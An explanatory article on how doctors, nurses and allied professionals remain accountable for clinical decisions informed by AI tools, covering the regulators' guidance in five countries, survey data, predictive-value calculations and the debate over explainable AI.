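# Healthcare professionals' accountability when they use AI

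## What it means to answer for a decision made with AI

Hospitals, clinics and general practices use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate risks, suggest diagnoses and write up consultations. An AI output is anything an AI system gives a clinician to use, such as a score, a flag, a recommendation or a drafted note. The clinician, who may be a doctor, a nurse or an allied health professional such as a radiographer, then decides what to do for the patient and remains answerable for that decision to the patient, the employer, the professional regulator and the courts.

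The software cannot answer in the clinician's place. *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the Master of the Rolls, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality under the law of England and Wales. It therefore cannot owe a duty of care, hold a licence to practise or pay damages, so a person or an organisation has to.

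### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Accountability is the duty to explain and defend a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences if the defence fails. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task or make a decision properly, and several parties can have it at once. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm. People use the three terms interchangeably in everyday speech and in a fair amount of official writing.

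Responsibility exists before anything goes wrong. The developer is responsible for building a tool that works, the hospital for checking that it works on its own patients, and the clinician for the decision about each patient. HSSIB, which investigates patient-safety problems in England's health service, said in September 2026 that managing the safety of AI is not one organisation's job.

Accountability tends to be spread unevenly. Patients' questions go to the clinician first, because patients have met the clinician and have usually never heard of the developer. Graham Lord, executive director of King's Health Partners, complained in Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice* that when something goes wrong with AI, responsibility often lands on clinicians even where they had limited control. If he is right, some clinicians have to defend outcomes that were largely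 determined by other people's choices.

Liability can be separate from both. When a doctor in a National Health Service (NHS) hospital is negligent, the hospital trust normally pays the compensation. The doctor may owe the patient no money but still have to explain the decision to the trust and the regulator. A mistake that a colleague corrects an hour later may harm nobody and so create no liability, but the head of department may well want to know how it happened. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators, includes professionals, institutions, developers and indemnity insurers among the parties to liability for AI. It wants the professional's share to be clear, proportionate and part of a wider system of accountability.

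### A missed tumour, and four places to answer for it

Suppose a general practitioner sends a 62-year-old with a persistent cough for a chest X-ray. The hospital's AI tool marks the film as clear. A radiologist with many other films to read looks at it, agrees, and signs it off as normal. But a small tumour is partly hidden behind the collarbone. Seven months later the patient coughs up blood, and a CT scan shows that the tumour has grown.

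The patient wants an explanation and can ask for one without proof of fault. They may ask whether a person looked at the film, whether the radiologist had already seen the AI result, and whether an earlier diagnosis would have changed the treatment. Saying only that the AI reached the same conclusion gives the patient no reason for the decision, and formal complaints often begin with a poor answer to these questions.

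The employer asks whether the radiologist followed the department's procedure for films that the tool clears, and whether the hospital had approved the tool for this use. The hospital can require retraining or supervision, and in a serious case it can discipline or dismiss the radiologist. An honest inquiry will also reveal the hospital's own decisions, such as how many films it expected one person to report in a day.

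In the UK, a doctor's professional regulator is the General Medical Council (GMC); a radiographer who had signed the same report would answer to the Health and Care Professions Council. The GMC assesses whether the doctor is fit to practise, and Mondaq's *An Overview Of The GMC Fitness To Practise Process For Doctors* describes how. Staff triage each complaint, then close it, pass it to the employer or investigate. An investigation can include independent experts and witness statements. After an investigation, the doctor receives the allegations and evidence and can reply in writing, which is the last chance to end the case without a hearing that is likely to be public. Two case examiners, one of them medically qualified, then decide whether there is a realistic prospect that a tribunal would find the facts proved and the doctor's fitness to practise impaired. The missed tumour would have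 to count as misconduct or deficient professional performance, and a complaint about a single misread film may well go no further than triage. In 2025 the GMC received 10,717 complaints from members of the public and only 190 from employers, so a complaint about the tumour would most likely come from the patient.

In civil court, the patient seeks money. To win, the patient must prove that the reading fell below the standard of care, which is the level the law expects of a competent professional in the same situation, and that the seven-month delay made the patient worse off.

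These four inquiries can reach different conclusions from the same facts. A court might award no damages after hearing that many competent radiologists would have missed a tumour in that position. The employer might still find that the radiologist skipped a second look that local procedure required.

### What each kind of tool leaves to the clinician

Much of this software is clinical decision support, which informs a clinician's decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. These tools differ a good deal in how much they leave the clinician to decide and how easily the clinician can check their output.

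Image readers analyse X-rays, scans, skin photographs or tissue slides. They outline a suspicious area, give a probability, or sort films into likely normal and likely abnormal. The clinician still interprets the same image, so image readers are among the easier tools to check. A "clear" result is harder to check than a flag because it doesn't point to a specific area.

Risk scores and alerts use data from the patient's record to estimate the chance of events such as sepsis or sudden deterioration. The clinician has no image to check the estimate against, and must decide whether to act on it and how quickly. The clinician also has to remember that the absence of an alert is an output of the system.

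Chatbots will list possible diagnoses for the symptoms a clinician types in, but the list depends on what the clinician thought to include. The clinician has to judge whether the facts in the answer are true and whether a diagnosis is missing. Many of these chatbots are not medical products. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reported on a survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries. Among those who used AI for work, 56% used general tools such as ChatGPT frequently or always, compared with 34% for tools made for clinical use.

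Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026) describes ambient scribes that transcribe a consultation, summarise it for the patient's notes and produce administrative documents. These scribes do not diagnose or choose treatment, and the clinician decides whether to approve the text they draft. That approval has clinical consequences because the next clinician will rely on the note to treat the patient, who could be harmed if the draft omits a drug allergy.

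AI agents carry out a chain of steps with little supervision. An agent might read incoming blood results, order a repeat test, write to the patient and book the appointment. The clinician sets limits beforehand and reviews the work afterwards, sometimes after the patient has received the letter. The clinician then mostly has to defend the decision to delegate, including the choice of tasks, limits and checks.

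### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Anyone who has to defend the use of an AI tool needs to know how often it is wrong, which developers usually report as two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Both are calculated among patients whose disease status is known. A radiologist who has only the tool's output needs its predictive value, which is the probability that a positive or negative result is correct for patients like this one.

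Predictive value depends on how common the disease is in the group, its prevalence:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Negative predictive value = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

Take an imaginary X-ray tool with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, and run it on 10,000 films from two different groups.

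| | Low-risk group: 1% have a tumour | High-risk clinic: 20% have a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Films with a tumour, flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Films with a tumour, marked clear | 10 | 200 |
| Films without a tumour, flagged | 990 | 800 |
| Films without a tumour, marked clear | 8,910 | 7,200 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 69% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 97.3% |

In the low-risk group one "clear" film in 892 hides a tumour. In the high-risk clinic it is one in 37, from the same tool with the same published accuracy. A patient whose cough has lasted for months, and who perhaps smokes, is closer to the second group than a healthy person having a routine check. A radiologist who tells the inquiry that the tool is "90% accurate" has therefore quoted the wrong number. (Sensitivity and specificity can themselves change when a hospital's scanners or patients differ from those in the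 developer's tests.)

### How many clinicians use AI

In the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* by the American Medical Association (2026), which represents US doctors, 72% of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question about use picked at least one use of AI from a list of 17. Another 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, and 19% reported no use. The American Medical Association (2026) combined the first two groups when it announced in March 2026 that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. It labels the 81% "awareness or use" in the survey report's detailed findings, but describes it simply as use in the report's summary and the press release.

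The 2023 questionnaire had no "unsure" option, so the fair comparison is 38% with 72%, a little less than double. Even this comparison is rough, because the association has lengthened its list of uses and in 2026 also counted partly completed questionnaires. A survey of 3,151 members of Doximity, an online network for US health professionals, found that 63% were using AI in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Survey: AI uptake highest among neurologists, GI physicians*. It seems safe to say that between three-fifths and three-quarters of US physicians use AI. The 9% who were unsure matter because a physician who does not know which tools the practice runs may be acting on AI outputs without realising it.

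In the American Medical Association's survey, physicians most often used AI to summarise research and standards of care (39%, up from 13% in 2024). Next came drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), documenting visits and billing codes (28%) and summarising patients' charts (28%). Only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12%. So an American physician who has to answer for an AI output this year is more likely to be explaining a summary or a note than the reading of a scan.

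UK figures are lower, and the best of them is old. In a survey by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, 29% of doctors had used AI in the previous year, according to the General Medical Council's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*. The journal article on that survey, *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems* (2025), reports that 929 doctors took part between December 2023 and January 2024. Of these, 16% had used diagnostic support and 16% had used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and scribes.

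Newer figures from the General Medical Council (GMC) do not measure how many doctors use AI. The GMC's *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* (2026) announced that more than one in four doctors had seen improvements that helped them give good care, with AI among the most cited. In the GMC's *SoMEP Barometer survey 2025 report* (2026), 26% of 4,606 doctors reported a helpful workplace change of any sort, including extra staff. Only 8% of all respondents cited technology, which included new record systems and electronic prescribing as well as AI scribes. Only 5% of the doctors the GMC invited took part.

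Surveys by other bodies fill some of the gap. In a June 2025 Royal College of Physicians survey of 571 hospital doctors and other physicians, 31% used AI daily or weekly and 63% used it rarely or never. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, also from 2025, found that 28% of 2,108 GPs used AI at work. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using ambient scribes by August 2025.

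Where GPs get their AI tools affects their accountability. In the college's figures, reported in Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, 13% of GPs used tools that their practice provided and 11% used tools they had obtained on their own. GPs in the second group may have nobody else's safety checks to cite. GPs in focus groups for Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* also suggested that some of the NHS boards that plan local care forbid all use of AI while others encourage it, so using the same AI scribe could be good practice in one area and a breach of policy in another.

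AI use has also outpaced trust and training. In Elsevier's survey, 49% of clinicians worldwide used AI for work, but only 21% in the UK and 19% in the US called AI tools trustworthy. Healthcare Management's *Majority of doctors using AI are optimistic about its benefits* reports that nearly 70% of respondents to the Turing Institute's survey lacked adequate training on their professional responsibilities when using AI.

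### Four abilities that accountability presupposes

It is fair to hold the radiologist to account for the missed tumour only if the radiologist could have done something else. The radiologist must be able to justify the decision with reasons that come from the film, the patient and the predictive value of a "clear" result. They must also be able to challenge the output, which means noticing that it might be wrong and having some way to test it. They need the time and the authority to reject it and report what the tool did not flag. Finally, they must be able to practise without the tool, because someone who can no longer read a chest X-ray unaided has no independent view to compare with the machine's. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) treats this last ability, independent clinical expertise, as a requirement for exercising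 judgment, overseeing the technology and remaining accountable.

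## What professional regulators require

A professional regulator decides who may practise a profession. It keeps the register, sets standards for the people on it, and can remove someone who falls far enough below them. It does not regulate software. In the UK, a separate body, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, approves medical devices, according to the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*. State medical boards in the US do not regulate tools either. If a badly built tool harms a patient, the patient can complain to the regulator about the doctor who used it, but not about the company that built it.

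### From a complaint to the loss of a licence

The regulator judges a complaint against written standards. For UK doctors, these are in *Good medical practice*. The 2024 edition requires doctors to report incidents in which a medical device, including a digital tool, puts someone's safety at risk. A radiologist who notices that an X-ray tool keeps missing tumours behind the collarbone and tells nobody has broken this rule, even if they have never misread an X-ray.

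If the GMC's case examiners send a doctor to a tribunal, it establishes what happened and then decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is currently impaired. A radiologist who has worked out why they agreed with the software's wrong "clear" result, and has changed how they read images, is therefore better placed than one who blames the software. The tribunal can take no action, restrict the doctor's work (by requiring supervision, for example), suspend them or strike them off the register. US boards have a similar range of sanctions, up to revoking the licence.

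A regulator can do all this without AI-specific rules, because existing standards on competence, consent and record-keeping still apply. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the 70 US medical boards. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) reports that inadequate medical records accounted for 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, when few doctors had an ambient AI scribe. A physician who signs a false note written by an AI scribe today could face the same charge.

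### What five medical regulators ask of doctors

Medical regulators that have written about AI agree that the doctor remains responsible for the decision, but differ in how much they add to that.

The GMC adds the least, with a page of questions and answers for doctors, physician associates and anaesthesia associates. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) has 14 numbered paragraphs, some using "must" and others "should". The Medical Council of Ireland's position statement of October 2025 has five principles, which a law firm summarises on Mondaq. The Malaysian Medical Council published more than ten pages in January 2025. Sara Jamieson, a medicolegal consultant at Medical Protection, explains them to doctors on its behalf in *AI in healthcare: Making sense of Medical Council regulations* (2026). The FSMB's text is advice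 to the state boards, which make their own decisions. The FSMB (2024) announced that delegates from all 70 boards had adopted the text, and it still lists it among its policies beside those of May 2026.

| | UK (GMC) | New Zealand | Ireland | Malaysia | US (FSMB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the tool | Work within your competence and keep up to date | Know its purpose, main capabilities and limits | Have a working knowledge of how tools function and when to use them | Use only tools that meet five tests of "reasonable confidence" | Know its design, training data and outputs |
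| Checking outputs | No mention | Check accuracy and fit for the patient, as far as reasonably practicable | Assess recommendations critically | Evaluate recommendations critically | Apply human judgement to every output |
| Rejecting outputs and keeping records | No mention | Note AI that influences a decision; give reasons for a significant rejection | Treat your own judgement as final; keep comprehensive records | Explain the disagreement to the patient and agree a way forward | Record how you used the output; document and defend any departure from it |
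| Telling patients | Discuss options, uncertainties and limitations | Tell patients about AI; get consent in three situations | Tell patients, in proportion to the use | Explain the use, risks and safeguards beforehand | Disclose when and how you use AI; get consent first |
| Keeping skills | No mention of practising without AI | Use AI only where you are already competent | Train in AI's capabilities and limits | Stay able to take over if the tool fails | Maintain your skill; beware of its degradation |

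UK doctors still have those duties where the GMC's column has gaps. A doctor who copies an unchecked AI summary into a patient's record, for example, still has to meet the general standards on care and records, but must work out alone how they apply.

**Understanding.** New Zealand doctors do not have to be AI experts, but they should know whether their digital tools use AI. The American physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered would struggle to meet this expectation. The FSMB expects much more of physicians, who should know enough about a tool's design and training data to judge its reliability and reduce its bias. Few physicians could find this out themselves. The FSMB seems to accept this, since it also asks the hospitals that choose the tools to educate physicians and show them performance reports.

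Malaysia restricts which AI tools a doctor may use. Jamieson lists five tests: a tool should follow clinical guidelines, suit the setting, be able to explain its decisions, have passed validation and come with clarity on liability. The last test is hard to meet because few legal systems have settled who pays when clinical AI causes harm. A doctor who read it literally could use very few tools.

**Checking.** The New Zealand council's rule that doctors should check any output "as far as is reasonably practicable" is easy to follow with an ambient scribe, because the doctor was in the room. It is much harder to follow with a sepsis score, because the doctor cannot see what produced the number. The FSMB does not want boards to ban such "black box" tools, but it expects the physician to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output and to explain why following or ignoring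 it met the standard of care. A physician can explain the decision from the patient's symptoms and test results. It is doubtful that they can also interpret how the tool reached its output, because any interpretation is a guess when nobody can trace the tool's steps.

Under the FSMB's policy, a physician who follows an AI recommendation must be ready to give a reason, and following it without one may breach the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who rejects the recommendation should record the reason and be prepared to defend it if the patient does badly. That reason should generally be that following the AI would have fallen below the standard of care. This is a demanding test, because a cautious physician could have good grounds to prefer one acceptable treatment over another, and those grounds would generally not meet it.

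The FSMB also doesn't allow physicians to ignore an output, because the record must show how they used it. New Zealand asks doctors for written reasons only when rejecting an output has significant implications for the patient's care, so they can dismiss a trivial alert without a note. That threshold looks more practical on a ward where software produces alerts all day.

**Telling patients.** The FSMB is again the strictest. It says physicians should get the patient's consent before using an AI tool in their care, because details from the consultation may go into the tool. Physicians must also be able to explain the diagnosis and options independently, and may not simply pass on an AI-generated list of risks. For the Medical Council of New Zealand, what doctors must tell patients depends on the AI's risk. A simple statement is enough for low-risk AI, but doctors must explicitly tell patients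 about high-risk AI that influences clinical decisions. They need consent to record a consultation, to share identifiable details outside the medical record, to use those details to train AI, and to give AI a significant role in diagnosis or treatment. In these situations, they should also tell the patient how refusing AI would affect their care.

All of this is straightforward for a GP with the patient in the room. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray usually does not meet the patient, so someone else has to mention the AI, perhaps the GP or the hospital in its appointment letter. The New Zealand guidance does not specify who should do this.

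**Keeping skills.** Jamieson explains most clearly why clinicians must keep their own skills. They need them to take over when the technology fails, to evaluate its outputs and to overrule it with confidence. The FSMB lists skill degradation among the harms of over-reliance, though it also warns that physicians who underrate AI may deny patients its benefits. New Zealand doctors may use AI only in work for which they are already skilled and trained. This rule protects patients from doctors who never had the skill, but does little about doctors who lose it after years of using the tool. Neither the FSMB nor the New Zealand council asks doctors to practise unaided for any set time or to prove that they still can.

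### Nurses and allied professions

There is less guidance outside medicine. In February 2026 the Professional Standards Authority and the University of Bristol held a workshop on how to guide professionals who use AI. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026), reporting on the workshop in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe UK guidance as limited and confined to a few disciplines. They give two examples, the GMC's page and the 2023 standards of proficiency for radiographers.

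The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), which regulates 15 professions including radiographers, was still collecting evidence in July 2026. Its *New research into the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a survey of registrants by the research company Ipsos UK. It also promised new information in the autumn on how to use AI within the HCPC's existing standards of conduct, performance and ethics.

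Guidance does not always help. One regulator's representative told the workshop that it had published guidance on AI for its registrants but often lacked the expertise to explain what it meant in practice. People in small professions often work alone and look to the regulator as they would to a manager, but the regulator can only refer them to someone else on technical questions.

These differences matter on a ward, where a doctor, a nurse and a physiotherapist may all act on the same deterioration alert. *If clinicians could be held liable for AI errors* (Smith and Ives, 2026) calls for unified guidance that would apply to both a cardiologist and a social worker. Workshop participants broadly wanted a looser approach, with consistent principles across the professions and more specific guidance for particular professions and uses.

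### The first complaints

Regulators have had few cases to test their guidance on. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health-service managers, reported in July that the GMC had received eight complaints in 2025 alleging that doctors used AI inappropriately, each about a different doctor. The GMC closed six at triage and investigated the other two. One investigation has closed, and the other was still open in July. The GMC received six more complaints, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026.

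The Nursing and Midwifery Council, which regulates nurses and midwives in the UK, received its first four referrals involving AI in 2025 and one more in 2026, each about a different person. One of the five had led to a full investigation.

Fewer than one in a thousand complaints that the GMC received from the public and employers in 2025 concerned AI. But a patient can complain about AI only if they know that a clinician used it. The missed tumour would probably reach the GMC as a complaint about a misread X-ray, and nobody would count it as an AI case unless the investigation found the tool's "clear" result. The count will probably rise as more doctors tell patients that they use AI, even if they use it no worse than before.

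None of the eight complaints from 2025 appears to have reached a tribunal, so doctors have no ruling from them on how much checking is enough and have to rely on the guidance.

### How far to rely on the tool

Telling clinicians "you remain responsible" makes clear who will answer for a decision but doesn't help them decide how much weight to give an AI output, which was a central difficulty at the February workshop. The 38 participants included 17 service users and 16 people from regulators. The organisers did not invite the professional bodies that represent clinicians, which had separate events, so the report reflects what patients and regulators think clinicians need.

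In one of the workshop's scenarios, an AI tool flags a tumour on a CT scan, but Lewis, a diagnostic radiographer, sees nothing there. The tool cannot show how it reached this result, but it may detect changes before a human eye can. Hospital policy allows staff to follow the tool, and the patient wants medication. The drugs may cause needless side effects if there is no tumour, but if there is one, it may grow while the team waits.

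Existing guidance gives Lewis's team little help. The Irish council tells doctors to treat their own judgement as final, but the tool is useful precisely because it may detect what they cannot see. The New Zealand council tells them to check the output, but they have already looked. They need the flag's predictive value for patients like this one, and perhaps a second scan after a short interval. A hospital that has tested the tool on its own patients could supply the predictive value, but a professional regulator could not.

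In another scenario, a social worker with a heavy caseload skims an AI summary for a couple of minutes and files it. The summary wrongly records that the service user, Kai, has had suicidal thoughts, and Kai has to go through an urgent mental health assessment. Participants agreed that the professional is responsible for the accuracy of the record. But they feared that employers would fill any time AI saved with more appointments and leave none for checking. One group suggested that professionals could use written guidance as leverage with employers who refuse them time to check.

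Smith and colleagues describe a "perfect storm" in which an employer requires or encourages AI, the professional has too little power to challenge it, and the professional keeps all the personal responsibility. They call the result a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher M. C. Elish, because the professional absorbs the impact as the front of a car does in a crash.

#### The regulators' reply

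Regulators prefer general principles to rules for particular AI tools. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) favors established principles such as patient autonomy and avoiding harm, and argues that rules for specific applications would fail because regulators cannot keep pace with the technology. The General Medical Council describes its guidance as a high-level framework that will still apply as technologies develop, but says the guidance cannot set out what doctors should do in individual situations.

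Participants at the workshop also argued that the word "AI" covers so many tools that a standard written for all of them might be too general to be useful. They added that the existing duties may already be enough, because clinicians have long dictated notes for someone else to type and have always had to check the result before signing.

AI drafting is only partly comparable to dictation. A typist may mishear a drug name but is unlikely to add suicidal thoughts that nobody mentioned. A clinician checking an AI draft therefore has to look for invented details that sound plausible as well as ordinary errors, which takes longer and requires a different kind of attention.

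The pace of change is a good reason not to write rules for each product, but it doesn't justify stopping at "you remain responsible", because a rule can specify the clinician's conduct without naming a tool. Smith and colleagues suggest, for example, that a regulator could require professionals to confirm that a tool is approved for the task, follow the guidance on its use, check that the output looks plausible, and report errors and concerns. These requirements would still apply when new models are released. They would also put pressure on employers, since a duty to report errors implies that the organisation must provide a way to report them. New Zealand's paragraphs on checking and on recording rejections are already much like this.

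Even these rules would not settle Lewis's case, because the output already looks implausible but may still be right. One workshop participant proposed that people should not use AI until they are better than it, which would rule out the tools with the most to offer. Regulators can probably specify how a clinician should check an output, but they cannot set the right degree of reliance in a general standard, because it depends on how accurate the tool is for a particular group of patients.

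### When no physician makes the decision

The guidance so far mostly assumes that a clinician sees the AI output before anything happens to the patient. The FSMB says that its boards should scrutinise a physician more closely as the tool's work comes closer to the practice of medicine. But if a system renews a prescription by itself, there may be no physician's decision to scrutinise. The FSMB foresaw some of this in 2024, when it advised boards to examine how their state's law defines the practice of medicine so that they could keep overseeing whoever provides care, "human or otherwise". The Medical Council of New Zealand is stricter about doctors who might delegate too much. It says that they cannot transfer their registration to an AI system and must not use a chatbot or avatar to impersonate themselves in medical practice.

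In the US, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is going ahead with a pilot of AI prescription renewals, although the state's Medical Licensing Board called for its suspension. In Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), dated 30 July, 11 organisations urged the FSMB to press state boards to oppose such systems until someone has reviewed their legality, safety and accountability. On 1 May, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint in a case about an AI chatbot, the first action of its kind by a state medical board according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026).

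The FSMB set up a workgroup that same month to write recommendations or model guidelines for the boards. According to the FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), the workgroup will concentrate on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a physician. It will also cover physicians' qualifications and oversight duties, consent, documentation and the standard of care. The group met in Washington in early October. In *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, the US health-policy organisation KFF put the draft recommendations weeks or months away. The FSMB will take comments before it adopts them. The recommendations will not bind the boards, but boards and legislators could turn them into binding rules.

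On 12 November 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) and the American Medical Association (AMA) released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI. Their priorities are to modernise oversight, address liability and prepare the workforce (*AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*, 2026).

Three days earlier, the association's delegates had voted to seek laws that protect physicians from liability when they decline an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such a law might not change what a medical board can ask, and the board might still want to see the documented reasons that the FSMB's 2024 policy calls for.

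## Justifying a decision that AI informed

When a medical board, a hospital or a patient asks a clinician to defend a decision, they want reasons. They should judge those reasons by what the clinician knew or could have found out at the time, rather than by the outcome, because a patient can do badly after a well-justified decision or well after a careless one. An AI output can be one of the reasons, but only if the clinician can connect it to the patient. For example, a radiologist who says "the software marked the film as clear" has only described what happened. The statement becomes a reason once the radiologist can add how often a "clear" result is right for patients like this one.

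### From an output to a reason

A clinician can defend relying on an output if five things are true:

1. They used the tool for its intended purpose.
2. Someone has tested it on patients like this one.
3. They know what the output means for this patient.
4. The output fits the other findings, or they can account for the mismatch.
5. They weighed the patient's wishes.

The list also works for overrides, because a failure at any step is a reason to give the output less weight.

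Suppose that this time the tool flags a shadow on the film of the 62-year-old with the cough. The radiologist first has to know what the developer built the tool to do. A tool built to find lung nodules in adults can't be relied on for a child's film, and its "clear" result doesn't rule out a broken rib. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that developers state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients. Many general chatbots have no stated clinical purpose, so a clinician who consults one has to justify the decision from sources they have checked themselves.

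If a hospital's older scanners reduce the tool's specificity from 90% to 80%, the tool raises twice as many false alarms. In a clinic where 20% of patients have a tumour, a flag is then right 53% of the time instead of 69%. A hospital can measure the tool's accuracy on its own scanners, but it needs many films. If it runs the tool on 50 films with known tumours and the tool flags 45, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Where 1% of patients have a tumour, the hospital would need about 5,000 films to find those 50. The hospital is responsible for this testing, and the radiologist is responsible for asking for the results. The results also become outdated. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, warns in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that AI models may "drift" over time.

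### Working out what a flag means

The third step needs some arithmetic. The earlier table gave predictive values for whole groups of patients. A clinician can reach the same figures from a single patient's starting risk by using the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the tool flags people with the disease and people without it:

Likelihood ratio of a flag = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9

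Odds after the flag = odds before the flag × 9

If a patient's starting risk is 5%, the odds before the flag are 1 to 19. The flag multiplies the odds by 9, making them 9 to 19, which is a risk of 9 ÷ (9 + 19), or about 32%. The same steps give the earlier table's 8% and 69% for starting risks of 1% and 20%. A "clear" result has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.90, so it divides the odds by 9.

| Chance of a tumour before the AI result | After a flag | After a "clear" result |
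|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

Suppose the radiologist estimates this patient's risk at 5% before looking at the film, based on the patient's age and how long the cough has lasted. The flag raises the estimate to 32%. A colleague might have said 3% or 10% before seeing the film, but the radiologist can explain how they reached 5%.

A sepsis score of 7 from an AI tool has no definite meaning until someone has counted how many patients with that score went on to develop sepsis. A nurse whose hospital can't provide that figure can use the score as a reason to examine the patient, but not to justify a treatment.

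### Other findings and the patient's wishes

A radiologist who also sees the shadow may become more confident than the evidence justifies, because the radiologist and the tool can make the same mistakes. If the radiologist were exactly as accurate as the tool and made entirely separate mistakes, a second positive reading would multiply the odds by 9 again, raising a low-risk patient's probability from 8% to 45%. But both may have mistaken the same overlap of a rib and a blood vessel for a nodule, and then the second reading adds very little. A second "clear" reading also adds little when the tumour is behind the collarbone, where it is hard for either to detect.

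Findings from another source are better support for a decision. An old film without the shadow, or recent weight loss, would count for more than a second look at the new film. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that doctors already weigh tests that disagree, such as a CT scan that suggests an infection in a patient whose blood shows no sign of one. The clinician also has to know what information the tool used. If a risk score already includes the patient's age, a doctor who raises the estimate again because the patient is old counts age twice.

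Even a correct probability doesn't settle what to do. In decision theory, a test or treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above a threshold:

Threshold = harm to a person without the disease ÷ (that harm + benefit to a person with it)

Suppose a patient considers finding a treatable tumour 19 times as important as avoiding an unnecessary CT scan. The threshold for the scan is then 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, so an 8% chance of cancer is enough to justify it. Because a needle biopsy can collapse a lung, the same patient might consider finding the tumour only 3 times as important as avoiding an unnecessary biopsy. That raises the threshold to 25%, so a 32% chance of cancer would justify a biopsy but an 8% chance would not. A frail patient who would refuse cancer treatment anyway gains little from a diagnosis, and may reasonably decline both the scan and the biopsy.

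This calculation shows why two patients with the same flag can rightly receive different care, though hardly anyone does it at the bedside. The radiologist, who may never meet the patient, can report the finding and the options. The referring doctor then has to find out what the patient wants.

### Whether the clinician has to explain the tool

The five steps do not require the clinician to know how the software produced the flag from the film. With many tools, nobody knows this, not even the developer, and people disagree about whether a clinician can justify a decision that depends on such a tool.

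Those who think clinicians cannot justify a decision informed by an opaque tool compare the tool with a specialist colleague. A GP who asks a cardiologist for advice can ask whether it allows for the patient's poor kidney function, and can change the plan if it does not. The GP cannot question an opaque tool, and so has to accept or ignore its result as a whole. It is also hard for the patient to challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

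Others reply that tested reliability is enough, and that medicine has long relied on it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer recurs, until trials proved it wrong. An experienced doctor's hunch can be as hard to explain as a neural network's output. If an opaque tool is more accurate, a hospital that prefers a simpler one will miss diagnoses it could have made.

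Cinà and colleagues take this argument seriously but reject the choice between testing and explanation, because a hospital can demand both. They add that trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative of ordinary patients, so developers could use explanations to discard an implausible model before paying for a trial. They also think drugs are the wrong comparison. They argue that complex software is like an X-ray machine, which only specialists may operate because its users need to understand how it can fail.

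A well-known pneumonia model supports their case. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients would die, and it rated those with asthma as lower risk than others. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The prediction was accurate for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Defenders of opaque tools can rightly answer that the model was built for the wrong purpose, because it predicted deaths under existing care and the hospital needed to know who required care. But the researchers noticed the problem because they could see how asthma affected the prediction.

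The comparison with drugs holds only for AI tools that have similar evidence. A drug trial measures whether patients who take the drug do better, whereas many tests of AI measure only accuracy on stored images or records. Unlike aspirin, an AI tool can also change when its developer updates it.

### Whether explanation methods explain

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods of explaining AI output are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. Many image tools, for example, colour the part of a scan that most influenced the result. If the colour covers a shadow on an X-ray, the radiologist will probably assume that the tool recognised a tumour there. But the tool may have responded to something else in the same place, and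 the radiologist can only guess which it was.

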